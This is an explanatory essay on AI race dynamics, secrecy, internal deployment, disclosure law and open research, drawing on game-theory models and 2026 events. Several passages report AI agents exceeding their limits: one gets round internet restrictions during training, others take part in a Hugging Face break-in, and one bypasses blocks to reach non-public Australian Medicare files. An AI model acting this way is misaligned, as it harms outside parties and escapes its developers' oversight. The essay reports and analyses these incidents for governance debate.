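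Allowing the loser to act also changes how a large lead affects safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the loser never gets to use what it has built, and the leader always becomes safer as its lead grows. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy technologies before they know how to make them safe, the effect of a larger lead depends on how hostile the states are. If they are only moderately hostile, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile, a larger gap increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work. A follower that dreads losing may prefer an unsafe system to none.

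### Can rivals stop together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and ask what would make such an agreement possible.

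In one model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they decide to stop. A firm that stops can't restart, but it keeps earning money from what it has built. The danger comes from pushing the most advanced technology further, so it ends once both firms have stopped. While the danger is small compared with the profits from further progress, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Later, each firm would rather stop, provided the other stops too.

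If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite limit. At this limit, the rate of disaster equals the proportional gain in profits a firm could make by continuing after its rival stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too.

Rivalry can still lead firms to continue for much longer before they stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the danger grows exponentially, and the firms' profits depend on the size of the market and how they share it. For one set of numbers, firms that always split the market evenly stop at time 1.0, when the rate of disaster is 0.3 per unit of time. If the more advanced firm gets a larger share, they can continue until time 3.5, when the rate is 0.8. The model includes only the firms' own losses. A firm that also cared about everyone else's would presumably stop sooner.

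If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, it can be rational for both to continue for ever because each expects the other to, and a disaster is then certain. The outcome also depends on trust, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop under any circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh study a case where both firms would be better off stopping immediately. With low trust, the race always ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race for ever. Faster detection doesn't always help, because at moderate trust it can tempt each firm to keep going until it sees the other stop.

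This is compatible with the finding that ignorance is safest, because the two models concern different information. Armstrong and colleagues ask what happens when rivals know how capable each other's projects are, while Fudenberg and Koh ask how quickly rivals learn that a project has stopped. An agreement would ideally reveal only whether projects have stopped, but an inspector who can confirm that a company has halted a training run will probably also learn how far the run had got.

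*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence. It assumes each government can either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. It varies the benefit of winning separately, from no advantage to winner-takes-all, and the smaller that benefit is, the harder it is to justify the 15% risk.

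### The case for racing

The models also support an argument for racing. A leader that is far enough ahead has time to take every precaution, whereas one that slows down alone may lose to someone less careful. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made this argument about countries. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely for a healthy lead. It could then give up part of that lead to allow time for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. It could also use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

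Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say in *Against racing to AGI* that the case for racing, which they oppose, rests on four assumptions: AGI is possible soon, whoever controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who controls it, and some other country is racing or probably will. A government that accepts all four has good reason to fear that an authoritarian state will use AGI to dominate the world permanently.

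Advocates of racing can add that aligned AGI might cure diseases and make everyone much richer, and that delay would postpone these benefits. They can also argue that slowing down doesn't help alignment research much, because researchers need advanced systems to study, and those systems may eventually do much of the research themselves. Finally, if an intelligence explosion is possible, a country that waits for clear evidence of danger may find that its rival is too far ahead to catch.

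Put this way, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with hypothetical payoffs, which they then revise to reflect their objections.

| What the two countries do | Payoffs on the racing view | Revised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
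| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

Racing increases several separate risks, which lowers the payoff for a mutual race. Better alignment would help prevent a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but would not by itself stop someone from using obedient AI to seize power, or stop a country from starting a war to prevent its rival from getting AGI first. AI might also locate an enemy's nuclear submarines and missile launchers, or make the enemy fear that it could. Laws and treaties reduce such risks, but they take time, and faster research doesn't speed up the political process.

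Racing could also make safety research less useful. Much of this research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, and a warning has little value if competition keeps the developer from stopping. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, racing doubles the speed of development, so researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. This is a good answer to the claim that safety research needs advanced systems, because researchers also need time to study those systems.

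Racing alone is less attractive because a lead may not bring domination. A country might have to be many steps ahead to dominate, and its rival could close the gap by stealing the model or sabotaging the leader's data centres. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, while stopping the best-equipped states would require about level five. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He concludes that governments should not give up lasting safety rules for such a temporary advantage. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, a smaller gap makes the race more dangerous.

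With the revised payoffs, racing never does worse than restraint. If the rival holds back, both have a payoff of 3, and if the rival races, racing has a payoff of 1 and restraint 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing is no longer a dominant strategy, which is correct only in the strict sense that racing isn't better in every case. Their argument works only if one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race, and they take no position on what to do if the rival is certain to race regardless.

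The table also shows how much influence a country needs over its rival for restraint to be the better choice. Suppose that if the country races, its rival is certain to race too. On the revised payoffs, racing then yields 1, while restraint yields 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it doesn't. Restraint is therefore better if it lowers the chance of the rival racing to below two thirds. On the original payoffs, it would have to lower that chance to below one third. These thresholds are not estimates, because the numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes, but they do show that the two sides of the debate mostly disagree about how a rival would respond.

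Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a deterrence proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, under which states would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Such threats might delay these projects, but better hardware and algorithms would eventually allow them to do without large, visible data centres. If cyberattacks stopped working, missile strikes would be the only way to carry out the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore prefer agreements that each side can verify, with penalties for cheating.

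Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to the United States and China. (Rendall's co-authors are Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, so the papers are not independent.) They see three dangers in a race: the United States might lose, the competition might cause a war, or humans might lose control of the AI. They think a preventive attack is unlikely for now, partly because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because both countries have nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion visibly under way might change that, and tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the risk.

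Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. It assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first and would then accept American terms. It also assumes that an American government would use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned, and they warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. The assumption about safety seems to be the weakest point in the case for racing, because a lead would let a government take precautions but wouldn't ensure that it did.

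### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues do not think China's government is already determined to reach superintelligence first. If it were, American restraint would be less likely to prevent a race. They write that China isn't obviously talking or behaving in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to it. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that were normal in the nuclear arms race. The United States has loosened its export controls and allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also pointed to the small amount of government money in frontier AI, the movement of researchers between countries, and the many advanced models whose weights anyone could download.

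Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that people and organisations associated with the United States almost entirely created the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Some of these people and organisations stand to gain from the story. Abiri notes that in a 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". A company that wants lighter regulation benefits if officials believe this warning, though it could still be true.

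There is reasonably good evidence against an open, national race on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but weaker evidence against a secret programme, which would not appear in speeches or published budgets. Chinese companies may also release their models for commercial reasons that could change. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Companies can also race without their governments. If a Chinese developer is only months behind an American one, each may cut corners because of the other, even if neither country's leaders have ever thought seriously about superintelligence.

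### Did rivals slow down in 2026?

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This closely matches Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead.

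Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work that summer. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported.

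These pauses were long relative to a typical lead, since two weeks is more than a quarter of the seven weeks for which the median leader has held first place on Epoch's index. They are therefore evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the models, in which a company in a close race can't accept any delay. But each company was responding to problems with its own systems that could lead to lawsuits and lost customers. A company has less reason to pause over a risk that would mostly harm other people.

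The pauses did not spread either. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week of OpenAI's September pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop for good and expect their rivals to follow, whereas the companies that paused did so briefly and expected to resume.

Amodei proposed something closer to a joint slowdown on 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Such evaluators could shorten the delay that makes the firms in Fudenberg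 and Koh's model race forever, if they are allowed to tell outsiders what they see. But promising to admit evaluators is easier than promising to stop, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay appeared.

Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Such individual caution may be enough when a faulty model mainly harms the company that releases it. It is less effective against a shared risk, because a careless company's mistakes can still harm a careful one. In August Zuckerberg had called for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would make an agreement with China harder.

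President Trump objected on more basic grounds, declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues) and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China and everyone else. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this statement expresses high enmity. It could also reduce trust, since a Chinese official who takes it literally has little reason to expect that the United States would stop if China did.

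Even so, the two governments agreed to talk. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel might prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But a joint pause would require a way to tell whether each side had stopped its training runs, and the channel would not provide one.

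Cooperation on safety research may be easier to achieve than a pause. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, although both countries continued to build the weapons.

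## Could the leading project be secret, and what would secrecy change?

Rivals can agree to stop only if each can see what the other is doing, and AI projects have several reasons to avoid being watched. A project can try to hide four things:

- that it exists
- how capable its systems are
- how they work
- what people use them for

A secret project may hide information from some groups but not others. For example, a foreign intelligence service may know something that the public has never heard of.

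A large project is hard to hide from suppliers or foreign governments. Leading models need huge data centres, which show up in satellite photographs, draw power from the grid and contain chips from only a few manufacturers. Investors want to know what they are paying for, and other researchers notice when well-known colleagues change jobs and stop publishing. But a company that already runs data centres can hide the training of a new model, because the buildings look the same whether the chips are training it or serving customers.

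A company can hide a system's capability from the public, and from most of its own staff, by not releasing the system and limiting who may use it. Leaks and accidents can still reveal it. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, it did not know that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Five days later OpenAI took responsibility, and outsiders learned that one of the models involved was an advanced internal prototype.

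Competitors learn how a system works by hiring the people who built it, and spies can steal the files. A company can therefore hide its methods from the public for years and from competitors for some months, but it may not be able to hide them from a determined state at all.

How a model is used is probably the easiest thing to hide, since a new use may need no new chips, buildings or staff. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, mentions reports in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. The target of such an operation might never find out which company's model had helped.

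### Who knew about the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. It built towns at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and near Hanford in Washington State. People who lived nearby could see the factories going up, but neither they nor most of the workers knew what the factories were for.

Most members of Congress voted to fund the Manhattan Project without knowing about it. In 1944 officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders from both parties, who secured the funding without explaining its purpose to their colleagues. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, had asked about the project in 1943 and dropped the matter when the Secretary of War asked him to. He received his first full briefing in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

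Informants in Britain passed news of Allied atomic bomb research to Soviet intelligence from 1941. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the silence suggested a secret weapons programme. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, later handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, also passed on information. Both men acted mainly out of political conviction. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

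The Manhattan Project hid its existence and purpose from most Americans but failed to hide even its methods from the Soviet Union. Its size threatened secrecy less than one might expect, because factory workers knew so little about the project. But scientists at Los Alamos discussed the work fairly freely with one another, which helped them find mistakes and also meant that one spy could learn a great deal.

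### Fewer people to keep quiet

An AI project might be easier to hide because it could need far fewer people. If AI systems did most of the research, a small team of scientists could direct thousands of them. These systems cannot talk to friends outside work, and the company can read everything they write and erase their memories. The company could also use AI to watch the remaining staff for signs of a leak, or to keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work.

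Several things would still make a secret intelligence explosion difficult. It would cost a great deal, and investors like to see growing sales. Training might depend on contact with customers. Foreign spies would probably find out, which would remove one of the main reasons for secrecy. But a company could buy most of the chips before the explosion began, pay for them by selling weaker models, and finish within a few months. These possibilities make it plausible that a well-known company could hide an intelligence explosion for a while, but they give much less reason to expect an unknown project to overtake the known ones.

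### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, predicts in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025) that the leaders of an AGI project will try to keep their AGI secret while they use it to automate their research. He expects them to fear a public backlash, a government order to slow down, and competitors who race harder to catch up. He guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears, and he expects them to want to keep AGI secret for longer.

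Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the systems were trustworthy, and an even smaller group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expects the White House to know about the secret project. A president who first heard about it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had already approved it would see the whistleblower as a traitor. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman system whose makers wrongly believe they have given it the goals they intended. If they had succeeded, the same few people would have unprecedented power.

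He used to favour secrecy because he thought openness would cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI aggressively to seize power. It seemed best to make sure good people got there first. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, so announcing a milestone would make little difference. He expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, and points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He has also become more worried about concentrated power, because he thinks even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse it in such chaotic circumstances.

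The claim that rivals are already going as fast as they can looks doubtful, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. A company might give up such pauses if it learned that a competitor had automated its research. The comparison with Stalin is stronger, although knowing that a model exists gives a government less than stealing it would.

Kokotajlo proposes a compromise that stops short of making companies publish everything. It would let the public know what the latest systems can do and let outside scientists study them, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. Once its models reached an agreed score, a company would publish its best internal results on all capabilities of interest. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish a safety case, a document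 explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and let its employees criticise the document without asking permission.

He estimates that this would bring ten to a thousand times as much brainpower to the problem. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, but more people could argue with them. One commenter on the essay thought this would do little to spread power, because the president would probably take control if the developers told him, and no existing procedure could find out what humanity as a whole wanted.

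### What disclosure gives away

Disclosure can speed up rivals even when it contains no technical detail, because it tells them what is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid its raw reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with comparable results and explained how it had trained it. DeepSeek may have started before it heard of o1, but o1's release at least showed it that the approach could work. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, disclosure can also add danger, because knowing one another's capabilities can lead rivals to take more risks.

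Wider access also helps people who want to copy or steal a model. If 10,000 researchers had access, some might lose or sell their passwords, and a rival could then collect the model's answers to train its own model. A detailed safety case might show a thief where the company's defences are weak. The damage could be much greater during an intelligence explosion, when a state that stole the leading model could use it to automate its own research and quickly catch up.

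Kokotajlo replies that people tend to exaggerate these drawbacks, and that project leaders and governments have a particular incentive to do so. He argues that China's spies would probably know the most important facts already, and that sharing arguments about safety would not help anyone race faster. This is more convincing for some secrets than for others. Citizens need to know what a system can do and what its owners use it for, but they rarely need to know the training method, which is what a competitor most wants. A company could therefore disclose much about capability and use while protecting its methods and weights, though the case of o1 suggests that news of a capability can also reveal something about the method.

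### Using a model without releasing it

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without releasing it. Apollo Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that developers will use the most advanced systems internally first, where hardly any rules apply. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it to the public.

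A company with an excellent automated researcher may have good reasons to keep it in-house. Chips that serve customers can't be used for experiments, and competitors can study a released model. Apollo Research worries that a model with the wrong goals could pass them on to the successors it helps build, and that a company could gain great power before anyone outside noticed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, decide who may use a model and for what, and share important information with governments.

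Safety testing has usually concentrated on public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, compares this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the main danger is to the customer. An AI model can cause harm before release, for instance if someone steals it or it acts against its developers' wishes. In 2026, unreleased OpenAI models took part in both the Hugging Face break-in and a breach of an Australian government website, which supports this argument.

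In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. He explains that before a release, a company has to build filters and user interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud providers, and train the model for tasks such as making slides. None of this helps it build its next model. New releases might also become unpopular if each one threatened more jobs.

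Even if the delay stayed the same, it would matter more as research sped up, just as a lead over a rival would. A four-month delay now puts the public about 5 points behind on Epoch's index, but at ten times the pace it would put them about 50 points behind.

In November 2026 Amodei called for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, one of five principles in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day wait.

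Patel wants to add a condition that the model must have been available to the public for at least 90 days. He argues that a company that doesn't trust a model enough to release it should trust it even less to build a successor. He compares using an unreleased model this way to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby.

The comparison works well for a model with unreliable goals, but less well for one that people might misuse. A company can supervise a few thousand employees far more closely than millions of strangers, a few of whom may want help with a biological weapon. Patel would allow time to build safeguards against such misuse, and would let public versions refuse to do advanced AI research. His rule would still give competitors three months to learn from each model.

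### How far behind were outsiders in 2026?

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and restricted access to an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, during that time. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei later said that the company had probably lost much of its lead of several months as a result. METR added the preview to its public chart of model capabilities in May, so outsiders had some idea of what Mythos could do before most of them could use it.

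The US government then widened the gap. In June it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public use, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). It lifted the controls at the end of the month.

OpenAI took a different approach in October, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Many of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer can check, so mathematicians could verify part of the model's work. But OpenAI chose what to publish, and outsiders can learn little from successful proofs about how often the model failed or what it could do in other fields, such as hacking.

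The best evidence of a wider gap comes from employees. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources were anonymous, and the published article gives no test results showing how large the gap was. However, the mathematics manuscripts make their claim more believable, and an Anthropic spokesperson did not reject the concern, telling Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

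Outsiders sometimes learn late what an AI has done because the company itself finds out late. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got round blocks on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. According to documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach in August and had logged it by the 12th. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day.

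According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI emailed the agency 84 days after the breach. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for up to 55 of those days, but for at least 29 it knew and did not tell the government. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models, none of which appeared to concern Medicare. OpenAI's procedure is to put cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track".

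OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and he supported mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Mandatory reporting could have reduced the 29 days, but reducing the 55 days would have required better monitoring.

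### What the law requires

The United States has no federal law designed to make AI developers disclose what their most advanced models can do. California and New York have passed their own, while the federal government relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. The table also includes a draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What the public learns | What officials learn |
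|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report on each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers' safety frameworks | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Executive order of June 2026 | In force, but voluntary for developers | Little, since the tests are classified | How a model performs, up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners |
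| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft published in June 2026 | The largest developers' safety frameworks | Critical incidents |

SB 53 is unusual in covering internal use at all, but developers send those summaries to the state's emergency services office and do not have to publish them. The law defines critical incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach would probably not have counted. The European Union's AI Act mostly covers models that companies put on the market, and much of it may not apply to models that developers keep in-house.

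The state laws may not survive in their present form. A December 2025 executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The draft federal bill would block state laws on AI model development for three years.

Companies can also comply with disclosure rules without revealing much. The blogger Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and kept a separate one for itself. Amodei has acknowledged a similar problem with Anthropic's long public reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

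The independent evaluators Amodei wants inside AI companies could look for such omissions. But Zvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. In his November essay, Amodei also called for risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and for public reports of serious incidents.

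Without such checks, outsiders cannot easily confirm even a decision to slow down. Anthropic says it postponed training its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin, but accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. Anthropic had also already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its share sale, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

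Employees can reveal what company documents leave out, but they may be penalised for it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the risks that worried this group were not yet illegal.

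SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law, but it mainly covers those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect all current and former employees, as well as contractors, who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

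Legal protection does little for a whistleblower whom nobody believes. If an engineer announced online that an intelligence explosion had begun, many readers would take it for the industry's usual hype. Internal messages or records of the AI's own research would be more convincing, but an employee might never see them if the project limited each person to one part of the work. If the government had classified the project, publishing them could also be a serious crime.

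## What changes when research, code or model weights are open?

Besides telling outsiders what its systems can do, a project can give away its research, source code, data or a finished model. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (circulated in 2016, published in a journal in 2017), Bostrom asks which kinds of openness would be good for the world.

Bostrom focuses mainly on how openness affects the control problem, which is roughly what others call alignment, and the political problem of getting the people who command an advanced AI to use it for the common good.

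### Science and source code

When a project publishes its science, others can use its ideas. Publishing the source code also saves them the work of turning those ideas into a program. Bostrom treats the two together because both let rivals start from where the publisher has got to.

In the short run, openness helps people use what already exists. In the long run it could slow research, because companies invest partly in the hope of being the only ones to profit from a discovery. But other incentives would remain. Copying takes time, so an inventor gets a head start, and talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish and build a reputation. Bostrom thinks a project that chooses to be more open probably speeds up progress a little, but he is unsure whether a law requiring openness would do the same.

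Faster progress leaves less time for safety research. Bostrom expects safety research to be fairly open anyway, so a general move towards openness would help it less than other AI research. But he thinks openness would affect the speed of progress much less than it would affect how close the race is.

If every project has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. Making an AI safe might take six months of extra work after the rest is finished, or a safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. As in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, only a project with a long lead can accept such a delay or slowdown without being overtaken, and the more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards.

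A closer race also makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, saying that the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI.

Who gains from openness depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, openness favours governments and rich companies, because they can buy more of it. If only one last idea is missing, openness favours small groups. In Bostrom's simple model of this, an AI requires k separate ideas, and a lone researcher has a probability p of finding any one of them in the time available. The lone researcher finds them all with probability pᵏ. A team of n people who pool their work finds any one idea with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the team is (q/p)ᵏ times as likely to succeed, an advantage that shrinks as k falls.

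If one person has a 10% chance (p) of finding a given idea, a team of ten has about a 65% chance (q) that at least one member finds it. When the AI requires five such ideas and nobody publishes, the team is nearly 12,000 times as likely to succeed as a person working alone. When four of the five are already public, the team is only six and a half times as likely to succeed.

Another disadvantage of openness, according to Bostrom, is that it makes a "singleton" less likely, his word for a world in which one agency, democratic or not, can solve the largest coordination problems. He worries about technologies that make attack much easier than defence, such as an engineered microbe that is easy to make and very hard to stop. The risk that someone will use such a technology grows with the number of independent powers that have it.

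Openness lets outsiders help improve both an AI's performance and its safety. Bostrom suspects that safety would benefit more, because developers can more easily deceive themselves about how safe their AI is than about how capable it is. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since they have less to gain from performance.

Overall, Bostrom sees openness about science and code as good in the near term but probably harmful near the end of a race to superintelligence. Anything published long before the end of the race will have spread by then, so a project could start open and close later. But a project that keeps the option of closing has not made a credible promise to share, and such a promise was one of the best reasons for openness. OpenAI has since followed roughly this path. Bostrom described openness as part of its brand identity, but it now keeps its best models closed.

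### Data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals

Bostrom says less about the other kinds of openness. Where he doesn't discuss an effect, the table infers it from his general argument.

| What a project shares | Speed of progress | Closeness of the race | Safety | Spread of power | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Small effect if the data suit only one application | Removes one advantage a leader might have | Can endanger users' privacy | Weakens owners of rare data | Much as for science and code |
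| Safety techniques | Little effect | Little effect, unless they reveal how the system works | Outsiders can find mistakes and add ideas | Little effect | Clearly good |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Little technical help to rivals | May make rivals race harder | People have more time to prepare | Governments can see when to intervene | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Little effect | Rivals who expect to share the gains can afford to go slower | Less pressure to cut corners | Favours projects whose aims many people support | Generally welcome |

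His verdict on capabilities is mixed, partly because people disagree over who should know about them. Technocrats may fear that a wide public debate would produce more anger than understanding, as they think happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. Supporters of direct democracy reply that the matter is too important to leave to programmers, chief executives and officials.

Bostrom favours partial openness, in which outsiders can work on a project's safety and supervise its plans without getting everything they need to copy it.

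### Present people and future generations

Bostrom's verdict on open science and code depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, people alive today would have a strong interest in getting it soon. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would care much more about avoiding a catastrophe that kept them from existing.

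Whether openness is worth a higher risk of human extinction depends on how much future people count. Suppose openness brought superintelligence forward by one year and saved the 1% of people who would otherwise have died that year. If only people alive today count, a rough calculation suggests this gain would outweigh an increase of up to one percentage point in extinction risk. If future people count equally, even a tiny increase in that risk would outweigh the gain, because there could be a vast number of them.

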